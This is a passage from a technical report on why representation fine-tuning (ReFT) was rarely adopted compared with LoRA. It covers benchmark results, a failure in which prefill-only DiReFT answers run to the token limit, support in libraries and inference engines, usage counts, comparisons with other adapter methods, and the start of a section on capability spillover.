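| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, OpenThoughts | 1.393 | 1.482 | 1.426 |
| Llama 3.2 1B base, Tülu-3 | 0.898 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| Llama 3.2 1B base, OpenThoughts | 1.444 | 1.552 | 1.518 |

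Raising the rank helped every time, but the prompt-only version at rank 64 never matched the all-token version at rank 1. DiReFT did a little better. On Tülu-3 with the 1B Instruct model, its prompt-only version at rank 64 had about the same loss as its all-token version at rank 2 (0.822 and 0.824).

The difference was harder to see in the answers. Across 16 pairs of base models trained on Tülu-3, the average scores for following instructions, general knowledge and GSM8K did not differ significantly (p = 0.083). In other words, if the restriction made no difference, a gap at least this consistent would still appear about 8% of the time. This is weak support for saying that the two versions are equally good. The prompt-only adapters scored 0.9 points lower on average, and on the 8B model they lost seven of the eight comparisons. (An appendix shows that one of the 8B adapters, prompt-only DiReFT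 at rank 64, almost completely failed, while the main results credit it with 50.6. Using the lower score changes the test only slightly, to about p = 0.07.)

With reinforcement learning, prompt-only adapters scored significantly lower, by an average of 2.04 points over 36 pairs (p = 0.014). On average, they scored 3.3 points lower on GSM8K and 2.8 points lower on the harder MATH problems, but almost the same on the coding test.

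Some of the scores behind these averages are doubtful. If the higher of the two published GSM8K scores for rank-8 LoRA on Llama is correct, the mean loss grows to 2.6 points. Other discrepancies would make the loss smaller. Rank-8 prompt-only LoRA with the Qwen model scores 25.3% on MATH in the main results but 33.3% in an appendix, and the higher score would turn a loss into a small gain. The typical loss seems to be about two points, with large variation between individual runs.

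### Answers that do not stop

Long answers are a natural test for problems, because each new token is further from the adapter's last direct action. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues expected the adapter's influence to fade until the model returned to its old behavior. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at rank 16 to write texts of a requested length, then gave it 120 writing tasks and scored the results for length and quality.

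Prefill-only LoRA did as well as ordinary LoRA at every length, so its influence did not fade. Prefill-only DiReFT unexpectedly learned to write at length but not when to stop. On most requests for 2,000 words or more, it continued until it hit the 32,768-token limit, and on the longer tasks it scored lower on quality than the untrained model. DiReFT with edits at every token did not have this problem.

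They tested two explanations. The first was that LoRA can directly change the matrices that produce the keys and values in the KV cache, whereas DiReFT affects the cache only through the residual stream. But LoRA also worked when they restricted it to the MLP layers, where it has no direct access to the cache either. The second was that DiReFT had too few parameters, but at rank 128 it still produced more than 7,000 words regardless of the requested length, and it hit the limit on over 70% of the longer tasks.

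The cause remains unknown. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues now suspect that LoRA changes how the model encodes the prompt, while DiReFT adds a fixed signal that cannot carry a condition such as "stop at 2,000 words". This is not quite convincing, since DiReFT's edit also depends on the hidden state and can in principle respond to the requested length.

The failure also raises serving costs. A 2,000-word answer takes about 2,700 tokens, so an answer that runs to the limit takes about twelve times as many decode steps, far more than doubling throughput can offset. This could not show up in the speed benchmark because it used untrained adapters and fixed the length of every answer in advance. Prefill-only LoRA is the safer of the two for long texts.

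### Prompts that requests cannot share

Many services begin every request with the same long instructions. With prefix caching, an engine can process those instructions once and reuse their KV cache for later requests. An adapter that changes the prompt's hidden states also changes the cache, so requests with different adapters cannot share it. With 512 adapters, the engine may have to process the same instructions 512 times and store 512 caches.

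Ordinary LoRA has this problem too, so prefill-only adapters are no worse in this respect. The benchmark had prefix caching switched off and used very short prompts, so it does not show how large the effect is. A service with long shared instructions might do better to put the adaptation elsewhere, such as in trained cache entries that follow the shared text. Such methods need no adapter during decode, but they lengthen the KV cache and slow attention. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues expect the throughput of these methods to fall between that of ordinary and prefill-only adapters, but did not test them.

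## Which training libraries and inference engines support each method

People who fine-tune models rarely write their own training code or inference engine, so they tend to choose from the methods their software already offers. LoRA had an advantage from the start, but two general training libraries also offered ReFT by August 2024, about four months after its release. The gap in serving was larger. vLLM had built-in LoRA support from January 2024, but Lanpouthakoun and colleagues still had to write their own fork to serve ReFT adapters in 2026.

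| Software | LoRA | ReFT | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEFT library | Documented | Not found in the overview of methods | Version 0.20 |
| Transformers | Documented, through the PEFT library | Not found | With PEFT library 0.19.1 or later |
| TRL (reinforcement learning) | Works through the PEFT library | Works through the redesigned *pyreft* | May 2026 |
| ms-swift | Documented, the default | Documented | ReFT since August 2024 |
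| Adapters | Documented | Documented | ReFT since August 2024 |
| *pyreft* | Documented, in combination with ReFT | Documented | ReFT since April 2024 |
| vLLM | Built in | Available in a fork | LoRA since January 2024, fork from May 2026 |

The table leaves out other training tools (Axolotl, Unsloth and LLaMA-Factory), other engines (SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and llama.cpp) and hosted services such as Thinking Machines' Tinker. It also omits EasySteer and similar extensions of vLLM that edit hidden states, so there may be another way to deploy a trained LoReFT adapter that the table doesn't show.

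### Two libraries that offered ReFT in 2024

ms-swift is a toolkit for training and running models from ModelScope, Alibaba's site for sharing them. On 22 August 2024, ms-swift announced a ReFT option and repeated the claim that it was 15 to 65 times more parameter-efficient than LoRA. ReFT is still one of twelve choices for a single setting in ms-swift's *Command Line Parameters*, so a user with a working LoRA command can switch methods by changing one word. A copy of the code on Hugging Face includes further settings for the rank and the layers to edit.

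AdapterHub's Adapters library added ReFT at about the same time. Safety's *Adapters*, a copy of the release notes, lists ReFT among the new methods in version 1.0.0, which AdapterHub announced in August 2024. AdapterHub's *adapters 1.2.0* still includes it. AdapterHub's *Overview and Configuration* explains that users add, train, save and share every method with the same functions. Switching from LoRA to ReFT mainly requires a different configuration object.

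A lack of training software can't fully explain why people kept using LoRA, because anyone who already used one of these libraries could have tried ReFT with little effort. Defaults may have mattered more than availability, since ms-swift trains a LoRA adapter unless the user chooses another method.

However, neither library made it as easy to get good results with ReFT as with LoRA. AdapterHub's *Adapter Methods* describes three forms of ReFT, called LoReFT, DiReFT, and NoReFT. NoReFT uses LoReFT's formula but doesn't force the rows of the matrix R to be orthonormal. By default, all three have rank 1 and edit only the first three tokens of the input, whereas the 2024 experiments edited tokens at both ends of the prompt.

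This default is a poor choice for models such as LLaMA, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden states of the first three tokens therefore depend only on those tokens. If every prompt starts with the same template, those hidden states are identical for every question. The Wh term in LoReFT's formula then never varies, so LoReFT acts as a trained constant that affects later tokens through attention. In arithmetic tests by Wu, Arora and colleagues, constant edits scored well below edits that varied with the input. The default restricts models such as RoBERTa much less, because their tokens attend to the whole text.

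The Adapters implementation of ReFT also had early bugs. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of adapters* lists fixes for text generation and orthogonal projection with ReFT in a release after version 1.0.1. Most users of language models want text generation, and orthogonal projection distinguishes LoReFT from NoReFT. Some people who tried ReFT in the first releases may therefore have had problems caused by the implementation rather than the method.

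ms-swift can train a ReFT adapter and run it with its own inference command, but users can't move the adapter to other software in the usual way, by converting it to the PEFT library's format. vLLM reads LoRA adapters in that format, and ms-swift's *Using Tuners* describes a function that converts saved LoRA adapters to it. The function gives an error for any other kind of adapter.

LoRA users also had more choice within ms-swift. *Command Line Arguments*, from an older version of ms-swift, lists three interchangeable implementations of LoRA and its quantized form: ms-swift's own, the PEFT library's and Unsloth's. If one was slow or faulty, users could switch to another.

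### The history of *pyreft*

Wu, Arora and colleagues released pyreft with their preprint in April 2024. They built it on pyvene, their group's library for experiments that read and overwrite a network's hidden states. An early ReFT package page, for version 0.0.4, gives instructions for installing from GitHub. Its first example trains a single edit of 4,097 parameters to make LLaMA-7B recite a paragraph about Stanford's language research group. The page also includes the chat model from the small-data instruction test, licensed only for non-commercial research.

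*What is representation finetuning?* explains that its library's interface was designed to resemble those of other fine-tuning libraries so that switching would take less effort. This largely worked for training. The user loads a model from Hugging Face, describes the edit in a configuration object, wraps the model, and trains it with a version of Hugging Face's usual trainer.

Generation is less familiar because the user has to pass in the positions to edit, under the label "sources->base". These terms come from the interchange intervention, which needs two inputs, a source and a base. ReFT has only the base input, so the user passes an empty value for the source. The positions for the base input go into three nested lists, ordered by edit, then by prompt, then by token. For one edit at the first five and last five tokens of a 40-token prompt, the innermost list contains the numbers 0 to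 4 and 35 to 39.

An interpretability researcher needs to choose which tokens and layers to edit, because an experiment may require changing the representation of one token at one layer and nothing else. Someone deploying a customer-service model would rather never think about token positions. *pyreft* has helper functions that calculate these positions, but the user still has to call the functions for each prompt and put the results in the right order.

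According to the *ReFT* package page, version 0.0.6 of *pyreft* added support for quantized models and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Users could also train LoRA and LoReFT together. In the example of joint training, a rank-4 LoRA adapter on one attention output matrix of a 7B model has 32,768 parameters, and a rank-4 LoReFT edit at the same layer has 32,772.

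Combining LoRA and LoReFT takes some care. The PEFT library wraps the model in extra code, so the user has to give *pyreft* a layer's full internal path instead of its number. Wrapping the model in *pyreft* also freezes the LoRA parameters along with the rest of the model, and the user must switch their training back on. A user who forgets this would train only LoReFT while believing that both adapters were learning.

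Stanford NLP presents ReFT in its README as suitable for serving "at scale", with one copy of the base model handling different users' tasks in the same batch. This is possible in principle, since each request can have its own edit, but the README's worked example generates one answer to one prompt. The group also invites anyone who wants to reimplement the library for better efficiency to get in touch.

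In 2026 the group (Lanpouthakoun and colleagues) rebuilt *pyreft* around a single model class patterned on the main class of the PEFT library. Users can save and load an adapter, count its parameters, or switch it off for comparison, using function names they already know from LoRA. The class passes any request it can't handle to the base model, so Hugging Face's trainer, TRL and a common evaluation program can work with the adapted model like any other.

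The redesign also simplifies choosing which token positions to edit. The adapter stores a rule, either prompt tokens only or all tokens, and the software works out which tokens the rule covers. Users no longer have to calculate positions for each prompt, but they lose some of the original flexibility, such as editing only the last token.

Timing probably limited how much the code released with *PreFT* in 2026 could help. For ReFT's first two years, its interface required users to learn ideas from interpretability experiments, while LoRA tools kept improving. The 2026 code is also a research release and is not yet part of the software most people install.

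### The proposal to add ReFT to the PEFT library

Being included in the PEFT library would have brought ReFT more users than ms-swift or Adapters could, because other software builds on the PEFT library. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains that Transformers, the company's main model library, works directly with every method in the PEFT library except those that train a prompt. Users can load, train, switch and delete these adapters without an extra wrapper. A new method therefore gets most of these functions once it is added to the PEFT library.

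A user called raven38 proposed adding ReFT to Hugging Face's PEFT library around April 2024, soon after the method appeared. Ecosyste.ms' *huggingface/peft issues and pull requests* shows that raven38 opened an issue (number 1654) and a pull request, or proposed code change (number 1657), both titled "Integrating ReFT". The issue drew nine comments and the pull request drew 17. Only two other pull requests on the same page of the listing drew more.

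The listing shows both as closed, without a reason. The maintainers may have accepted or rejected the code, since GitHub counts a pull request as closed in either case. However, the library's current overview of methods includes LoRA, several of its variants and IA³, but not ReFT.

Hugging Face's *Contributing to PEFT* asks contributors who want to add a new method to the library to open an issue first, link to the paper, and supply an implementation with at least one working example. They can add full documentation and tests later. The maintainers accept a new method only if there is evidence that people want to use it.

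This last requirement is sensible for maintainers, who have to keep every accepted method working as models and other software change. It can also make it hard for a new method to gain users, because many people won't try something that their usual library lacks. Nothing in the listing connects the requirement to what happened to pull request 1657. Some new methods still get in. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* now includes DEFT, a method for image generators whose paper has a 2026 citation.

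ReFT also fits the library's structure less well than most methods. Hugging Face describes adapter methods there as extending existing weights, usually in linear or convolutional layers. The library does support one method that edits activations, IA³, which rescales them. But IA³ attaches to particular matrices and applies to every token, so users can merge it into the weights. The original ReFT attaches to the residual stream and needs a list of token positions for every prompt. Supporting it would have required code to pass those positions through training and generation, which LoRA never needed.

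Acceptance would still not have given ReFT the same support as LoRA. According to the same overview, some methods don't work with quantized models, and support for merging or for using several adapters at once also varies. Prompt tuning, which trains extra input vectors, is in the PEFT library but not in the direct Transformers integration. Hotswapping, which replaces one adapter with another inside a running model, works only for LoRA.

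Belanec, Srba and Bielikova (2026) argue in *PEFT-Factory* that many other new fine-tuning methods are also hard to reproduce, deploy or compare. To address this, they built a framework, derived from LLaMA-Factory, that includes 19 methods and lets researchers add their own. This makes a method easier to test, but someone still has to add it to an inference engine before a company can use it at full speed.

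### From training to deployment

Suppose a company wants to adapt Llama 3.1 8B separately for each of its customers and serve all the adapters from one copy of the model in vLLM. With LoRA, each step uses existing software. With LoReFT, the company can get through training without much trouble but runs into difficulties afterwards:

| Step | LoRA | LoReFT with the original *pyreft* | ReFT with the 2026 software |
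|---|---|---|---|
| Train on a quantized model | Documented | Documented | Experiments ran in 16-bit precision |
| Train on several GPUs | Documented | README shows a single device | Done with a patched trainer |
| Save the adapter | Standard files | *pyreft*'s own format | Functions patterned on the PEFT library |
| Load it into vLLM | Built in | **Custom code** | Fork of vLLM |
| Choose an adapter for each request | Built in | **Custom code** | Fork of vLLM |

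Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits, so a smaller GPU can train an adapter. The company's model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at four bits. Transformers can load the smaller version before the user adds a LoRA adapter, and *pyreft* accepts a model loaded the same way, so neither method needs custom code to use a quantized model. ReFT suits quantized models well because it edits hidden states and doesn't need to read or change the compressed weights.

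Transformers supports ZeRO-3 and FSDP, two standard systems for splitting the weights of a model too large for one GPU across several. Its trainer already includes adjustments for LoRA. With FSDP, it changes how layers are grouped so that the LoRA matrices are handled correctly, and with ZeRO-3 it leaves the frozen weights out of saved checkpoints. If the model is also quantized, the trainer adjusts the numerical precision to match.

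The *pyreft* README shows training only on a single device, as in the 2024 experiments. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues later trained adapters for the 8B model on two H100 GPUs with FSDP, using a modified version of Hugging Face's trainer for both ReFT and LoRA. It is not clear how many of the changes ReFT required. Their work shows that ReFT can be trained on more than one GPU, but a company starting in 2024 would have had to find this out for itself.

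Saving a LoRA adapter produces two small files, one with the trained weights and one with the settings. The settings include the name of the base model, so a single command can later load the model and attach the adapter. With the original *pyreft*, the user moves the adapter off the GPU, saves it with the library's own function, and later loads it in a separate step. The library can also upload the result to Hugging Face. This is easy enough inside *pyreft*, but other software can't read the adapter unless someone adds support for the format.

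vLLM accepts LoRA files as they are. To use a LoReFT adapter from the original *pyreft* library with vLLM, a company would have to write code that reads the saved edit, inserts it after the right layers, and finds the token positions to edit in each request. Hugging Face's tool for converting other adapters to LoRA format doesn't help, because a ReFT edit doesn't change the model's weights.

Serving ReFT with vLLM raises some problems that are hard to foresee. When vLLM loads a model, it checks that every expected weight is in the base model's files. The ReFT parameters aren't there, so Lanpouthakoun and colleagues had to change the check to stop it from raising an error. vLLM also starts several worker processes, and Python's usual way of sending an object to another process fails for LoReFT's orthonormal matrix. The researchers instead send each worker a description of the adapter, and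 the worker rebuilds it. Neither problem is fundamental, but a company would have to find and fix both before serving its first request.

The redesigned *pyreft* hides these details. One function starts the forked engine from a saved adapter, without first loading the model in Transformers. GPU memory then holds one copy of the base model instead of two, which saves about 16 gigabytes for the company's model. But the company depends on a research fork that supports few models. When vLLM adds a new model or fixes a security problem, somebody has to port the change to the fork.

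Without the fork, the company could generate answers with *pyreft* instead of an inference engine. This would be fine for a demonstration or a few users, but at larger scale it would lack the batching and memory management that make engines fast. With five adapters in the S-LoRA tests, a simple server built on the PEFT library was about nine times slower than S-LoRA. Those tests used LoRA, and nobody seems to have measured the same gap for *pyreft*, but saving a few megabytes per adapter would hardly make up for such a slowdown.

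The last step is switching between customers. In vLLM, each request can name its own LoRA adapter. Transformers can also keep several adapters in memory and activate one by name. If the company has compiled the model to make it faster, loading another adapter normally triggers recompilation. LoRA's hotswapping avoids this by overwriting the old adapter's weights in place, as long as the user sets a maximum rank in advance. The fork of vLLM has its own version of per-request switching for ReFT, but Transformers doesn't support hotswapping for it.

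Engine support matters even before deployment if the company trains by reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate many answers during training and most setups use an inference engine for this. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues used four H100s for Llama 3.1 8B, two for training and two for generating answers with vLLM. The engine needs the new version of the adapter after each update, or it will keep generating answers with the old one.

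So they also connected their fork to TRL, a reinforcement learning library that already worked with LoRA. The lack of engine support may help explain why ReFT's reinforcement learning results came two years after its first benchmarks. Reinforcement learning became one of the main ways to improve language models in that period, but anyone who wanted to try it with ReFT would first have had to build much of this software.

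## How often each method is used, and how other LoRA alternatives fared

In June 2026, Hugging Face published a count of 20,834 model cards that each mentioned exactly one parameter-efficient method. LoRA was the method on 20,509 of them, or 98.4%. (A model card is the page on which people describe a model they have uploaded to the Hugging Face Hub, the company's site for sharing models.)

The remaining 325 cards were spread across all the alternatives. The PEFT library contains more than 40 methods, so the alternatives averaged at most about eight cards each. Low use is therefore normal for methods that compete with LoRA. Problems particular to ReFT, such as edits that don't merge, may help explain its low use, but they can't explain the low use of the other methods.

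Hugging Face doesn't explain how it chose the cards. If it drew them at random, chance would shift the 98.4% by less than 0.2 points either way, so the more serious concern is which cards could enter the sample at all. A card that compares LoRA with another method drops out because it mentions two, and a card that names no method drops out as well. A mention also doesn't prove that the uploader trained the model that way. Hugging Face calls its estimates imperfect and gives two others as a check:

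| Where Hugging Face looked | What it counted | LoRA's share | Largest alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Hub | 20,834 model cards naming one method | 98.4% | Not listed |
| A site for image-generation models | 7,485 identified adapters among 10,000 files | 95.0% | LoCon 4.8%, DoRA 0.1% |
| GitHub | Code that imports a method from the PEFT library | 71.3% | LoHa 3.7%, AdaLoRA 3.5% |

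Every adapter that Hugging Face identified on the image site was LoRA or a close relative. LoRA itself had a 95% share, and the others were LoCon, which extends LoRA to the convolutional layers of image generators, and DoRA, another LoRA variant.

The alternatives account for 28.7% of the GitHub search results, compared with 1.6% of the model cards. The GitHub figure probably overstates how much people use them, because the search also finds software that supports many methods. A program that imports ten methods can appear in ten searches even if nobody has trained anything with it. People may also try other methods more often than they publish the results, which could explain part of the gap.

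LoRA may dominate because it works best for most people. Hugging Face cites a study in which LoRA matched supposedly better methods once its learning rate was tuned. Hugging Face's other explanation is that LoRA became popular early, which brought it more tutorials and better software support, and these brought more users. Both can be true, because if a new method is only slightly better than a well-tuned LoRA, a small difference in convenience is enough to keep people from switching.

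### ReFT adapters that the counts miss

None of these three counts measures ReFT use well. The GitHub search covers only methods in the PEFT library, which doesn't include ReFT. The model card search misses some ReFT adapters because they have no card.

pyvene's *reft_chat7b_1k* is an adapter that ReFT's inventors uploaded to the Hub. It consists of a settings file and eight files of about 100 kilobytes, one for each edit. In November 2024 the page displayed "No model card", and pyvene had nine downloads of the adapter in the preceding month. An outside user, HFHAB, in *reft_model*, also shared a ReFT adapter without a card. The *pyreft* library can upload an adapter with one line of code, but a description is left to the user.

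This gap would have to be very large to change the overall result. For ReFT to reach 5% of the total, about 1,100 unseen ReFT adapters would have to be added to the 20,834 cards in the sample, assuming no LoRA adapters lack cards. None of the sources considered here counts the ReFT adapters on the Hub. PEFT library adapters are also easier to find there, because Hugging Face's models page has a filter for them.

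Private use is a larger gap in the data. Companies that train an adapter for each customer have little reason to publish them, and hosted services may not reveal which method they use. LoRA probably dominates private use too, because companies need inference engines and those engines support LoRA best. This is a guess based on the software, and no public count can confirm it.

### Downloads and stars

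Download counts are a second measure of use, this time with figures for ReFT itself. DepScope lists 2,651,957 downloads of the PEFT library in one week of April 2026 and 338 weekly downloads of Stanford NLP's *pyreft* in early May, a ratio of about 7,800 to one.

| Measure | *pyreft* | PEFT library |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads in a week | 338 (May 2026) | 2,651,957 (April 2026) |
| Downloads in a month | 2,449 (August 2025) | 8,801,583 (May 2026) |
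| GitHub stars | 1,510 (August 2025) | 19,401 (August 2025) |
| GitHub forks | 128 (August 2025) | 2,006 (August 2025) |
| Packages that depend on it | No figure available | 192 (about mid-2024) |

A download is one retrieval of the package from PyPI, the public index of Python software, by a person or an automated system. Developers often have automated systems that install a program's requirements from scratch every time they test the program. According to PyPI Stats, most of these systems use the same installation tools as people do, so their downloads look the same as people's in the records.

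The PEFT library's download total also includes downloads by people who never chose it, because installing a package that depends on PEFT can install PEFT too. code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* page lists 192 such packages. The total also covers all of the library's methods, so it doesn't measure LoRA alone.

These problems inflate the ratio, but they can't account for all of it. If 99% of the PEFT library's downloads were automatic and none of *pyreft*'s were, the PEFT library would still have about 26,500 non-automatic downloads a week, 78 times as many as *pyreft*. The trackers also disagree, though the difference matters little when the ratio is in the thousands. The monthly figure for the PEFT library (*peft* on PyPI) works out to about 2.05 million a week, over 20% below DepScope's figure from a few weeks earlier.

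The *pyreft* count misses some users too. Stanford NLP also gives instructions for installing the latest version from GitHub, and PyPI doesn't record those installs. People who train ReFT through ms-swift or Adapters don't need *pyreft*.

Downloads of *pyreft*, Stanford NLP's library, seem to have fallen from 2,449 in a month of 2025, or about 570 a week, to 338 in one week of May 2026. A single week is weak evidence, but a decline is plausible because the latest release on PyPI, from February 2025, requires exactly version 4.45.1 of Transformers. Someone who wanted to adapt a newer model, or whose other software needed a newer Transformers, would have had compatibility problems. The May count is also too early to show whether the redesigned library attracted more users.

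The comparison looks different in GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks that anyone with an account can give without installing the software. In August 2025, *pyreft* had about a thirteenth as many stars as the PEFT library, which had 19,401 according to Ecosyste.ms' *github.com/huggingface/peft* page. Stanford NLP's *pyreft* repository also kept gaining stars, adding 49 in one 90-day period to a base of about 1,500, which would be 13% in a year. The PEFT library grew by the same percentage between May 2025, when it had 18,293 stars according to Ecosyste.ms' *huggingface/peft* record, and May 2026, when it had 20,706.

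The gap in downloads is a factor of thousands, far larger than the factor of 13 in stars. Automatic downloads explain some of the difference, but many people who build language models still seem to have heard about ReFT, found it interesting and kept using LoRA. Lack of publicity is probably not the main reason ReFT is little used.

Bug reports and questions take more effort than stars and usually come from people who have tried the software. According to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / stanfordnlp / pyreft issue stats*, 39 people had opened 69 issues by November 2024, about seven months after the release. The maintainers closed issues in a week on average, so neglect doesn't explain why so few people adopted the method in its first year.

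### A second method called ReFT

The abbreviation ReFT also stands for reinforced fine-tuning, which uses reinforcement learning to improve reasoning on problems such as mathematics, so searches for the abbreviation will count both methods. SourcePulse's *mwp_ReFT* page lists 552 stars for a reinforced fine-tuning repository. Adding those to *pyreft*'s stars would inflate the total for representation fine-tuning by more than a third.

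The surrounding words don't always show which method "ReFT" refers to. Both methods fine-tune language models, and researchers have tested both on mathematics. Since 2026 they have also trained representation edits by reinforcement learning, so even "ReFT with reinforcement learning" could mean either one. Searching for the full name or for *pyreft* is safer, although it will miss people who use only the abbreviation.

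### Methods with some of ReFT's missing advantages

If one missing feature explained ReFT's low use, methods with that feature should have done better. Several alternatives to LoRA make rough comparisons possible:

| Method | Merges into the weights | In the PEFT library | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoRA | Yes | Yes, as a LoRA variant | 11 of 7,485 adapters on the image site |
| IA³ | Yes | Yes | At most 3.5% of GitHub imports |
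| Prefix tuning | No | Yes | At most 3.5% of GitHub imports |
| Activated LoRA | No | Yes, as a LoRA variant | Counted with LoRA, if at all |
| OFT | Yes | Yes | None identified on the image site |
| ReFT | Usually not | No | 338 downloads of *pyreft* in a week |

The 3.5% limits for IA³ and prefix tuning come from Hugging Face's ranking of methods by share of imports. AdaLoRA ranked third, so neither could have had a larger share. Each also had at most 325 of the model cards, and probably far fewer, because 325 is the total for all the alternatives.

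#### DoRA

DoRA is perhaps the fairest comparison by age, since it appeared in February 2024, two months before ReFT. It rescales LoRA's updated matrix to trained magnitudes, and the result is still an ordinary matrix, so a user can merge it.

On the image site, 11 adapters used DoRA and 7,111 used LoRA. DoRA may be more common among language models, but the other two counts can't show whether it is. The PEFT library treats DoRA as a form of LoRA, so a model card for a DoRA adapter may well mention both names, which would exclude it from the sample.

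On the image site, at least, LoRA alternatives that could be merged still attracted few users. One reason may be that it is uncertain whether they give better results. DoRA lost its lead over LoRA when *ChainDoRA* compared the two under identical settings. DoRA also trains more slowly, because the software has to recompute the size of the updated weights at every step.

#### IA³

IA³ resembles ReFT more closely, because it also changes a model's activations. It multiplies each entry of a matrix's output by a trained number. If l is the list of those numbers and D is the matrix with l on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

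l ⊙ (Wx) = (DW)x

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A user can therefore replace W with DW and remove the adapter. In the MLP, IA³ rescales the input of the down matrix instead, which merges in the same way.

IA³ trains fewer parameters than ReFT. On LLaMA-7B, it normally trains 4,096 parameters for the keys, 4,096 for the values and 11,008 for the MLP in each layer, or 614,400 across all 32 layers. That is less than a third of the 2,097,408 in the LoReFT adapter that produced the 2024 reasoning scores.

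IA³ has had good software support for years. The PEFT library's README still links to a guide on it, and researchers such as Belanec and colleagues include it in benchmarks. Its adapter is very small, it can be merged into the model's weights, and it is in the standard library, all of which might have helped ReFT. Its low share of imports suggests that these advantages are not enough for wide use either.

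IA³ is less flexible than LoRA and ReFT. It can only scale individual entries of an activation vector, while LoRA and ReFT can combine entries and write the result in a new direction. If this makes IA³ less accurate on difficult tasks, its low use is weak evidence of how a more accurate method with the same support would have done.

#### Prefix tuning

Prefix tuning appeared in early 2021, some months before LoRA, but did not become as widely used. For every layer, it trains key and value vectors that attention treats as if they came from extra tokens in front of the prompt. The model's weights don't change, so there is no weight update to merge into them.

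Like prompt-only ReFT, prefix tuning needs no adapter during decoding. But its extra vectors lengthen the KV cache, and LoRA's inventors objected that these vectors reduce the sequence length available for the task. They also found that prefix tuning was difficult to optimize and that its scores did not rise steadily as the number of parameters grew.

LoRA overtook this older method, probably because LoRA was easier to train and its weights could be merged into the base model. This counts against the simplest form of the argument that LoRA is widely used because of its early lead. These advantages could have given LoRA its initial lead in software, which then grew. The PEFT library dates from November 2022, and the list of supported methods on PyPI's *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)* page for an early release begins with LoRA. The quickstart example in the README still trains a LoRA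 adapter, so newcomers who copy it use LoRA without comparing it with other methods.

#### Activated LoRA

IBM researchers introduced Activated LoRA in 2025. The base model processes the early part of a conversation without an adapter. When a chosen sequence of tokens appears, the adapter switches on and changes the weights from that point onwards. Like ReFT, the method depends on token positions, so a user can't simply merge the adapter into the base model's weights.

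With Activated LoRA, every adapter can reuse the KV cache for the earlier text because it is the base model's own. Suppose five adapters each perform a different check on a conversation of 10,000 tokens. With ordinary LoRA, the engine has to process the conversation five times, or 50,000 tokens in all. Activated LoRA, unlike prompt-only ReFT, lets the engine reuse the cache it built during the conversation and process only the short instruction for each check.

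Hugging Face documents Activated LoRA on its page about LoRA. The method trains the usual A and B matrices on ordinary weight matrices, so existing software can keep most of its code and add a rule about positions. In Lanpouthakoun and colleagues' fork of vLLM, prompt-only LoRA likewise needed much less new code than ReFT. Position-dependent editing therefore doesn't rule out software support, and adding that support can take less work when a method resembles LoRA.

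This case cannot show whether such a method attracts users, because Hugging Face would count the adapters as LoRA and the method is still new.

#### OFT

OFT gives the strongest reason to doubt that people choose the method with the best results. It beat LoRA in Hugging Face's image test, and switching to it within the PEFT library means changing only two lines of code. Yet Hugging Face identified only LoRA, LoCon and DoRA adapters on the image site.

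But OFT's lead in that test was small, and the test used only one object. Users of the site may also have trained their adapters before the PEFT library had its current version of OFT, or with other tools that did not offer it. Still, OFT's case suggests that a small benchmark advantage does little to move people away from a method they already know.

#### What the comparisons can settle

The list has too few methods to isolate a cause, and no two of them differ in just one respect. DoRA differs from ReFT in whether it can be merged into the model's weights, in its formula, in its software support and in the models people use it with. IA³ differs from ReFT in merging and support, but it is also less flexible. The figures for several methods are also only upper limits.

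Being able to merge did not make DoRA or IA³ popular, and inclusion in the PEFT library did not make IA³, prefix tuning or OFT popular. ReFT might have gained some users if it had been able to merge, or if the PEFT library had accepted it in 2024, but there is little reason to think it would have taken a large share from LoRA. Being able to merge and being easy to install may still be necessary for wide use.

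Hugging Face's tool for converting other adapters to LoRA format could provide a better test, because it removes much of the serving disadvantage for the methods it supports. If limited engine support is holding those methods back, their share of model cards should rise after June 2026. If their share stays near 1.6%, habit or a lack of clear benefits becomes the more likely explanation. The tool cannot convert ReFT, so ReFT would serve as a rough comparison.

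### Use in research

ReFT has done better among researchers than in everyday fine-tuning. In December 2024, RepositoryStats ranked ReFT's repository, stanfordnlp/pyreft, 20th by stars among 169 repositories tagged "interpretability" and placed it in the top 8% of the nearly 600,000 repositories the site tracked. This is a success for research code, and the PEFT library is an unusually high standard to compare it with.

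ReFT's inventors present it partly as an interpretability tool. The *Who are we?* page for pyvene, their library for editing hidden states, describes the group as interested in the interpretability of language models. It lists *pyreft* beside pyvene and AxBench, their benchmark of interpretability methods. In *What is representation finetuning?*, Wu, Arora and colleagues hoped that others would see ReFT as more than "another PEFT method to benchmark against" and would use it to study how language models work.

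Researchers can also use ReFT for edits that would be awkward with LoRA. Stanford NLP's documentation suggests a single edit to the joined hidden states of the last two tokens, or separate edits for two groups of tokens. An edit to one token could also depend on how similar two other hidden states are. These options are valuable for testing what a model represents and where, but a company that wants its model to answer in the right format would rarely need them.

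Others have tested and altered ReFT, including Hill in his experiments and AdapterHub with NoReFT, and the original group revised it substantially in 2026. LoRA nevertheless remained the leading method.

Research use is a poor guide to practical use. A paper that includes LoReFT as a baseline makes it more visible even if LoReFT loses, and the adapter may never run again after the experiment. Researchers can also accept a custom library and slow generation, because an experiment only has to work long enough to produce a result. Some comparisons, such as *PEFT-Bench*, leave LoReFT out.

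## What the adoption record says about capability spillover

ReFT's low use is relevant to a broader dispute about interpretability. Some researchers worry that learning how neural networks work speeds up progress in AI capabilities as well as safety. This side effect, called capability spillover, occurs when research meant to understand or secure AI systems lets them do more or work more efficiently.

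ReFT is a natural test of capability spillover because its inventors present it as a case of interpretability improving models directly. Wu, Arora and colleagues trace the method in *ReFT* to causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, and to work that steers a model by adding vectors to its hidden states. They see their advance as learning the steering through training instead of leaving it as a step after the analysis. Orgad, Barez and colleagues also credit interpretability with inspiring ReFT in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), and list the method among the field's most concrete and best-tested results.

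Orgad and colleagues mean this as praise, but someone who worries about spillover could read it as a warning. Either reading makes sense only if ReFT has changed what people can do with AI.

### The dispute over interpretability and capabilities

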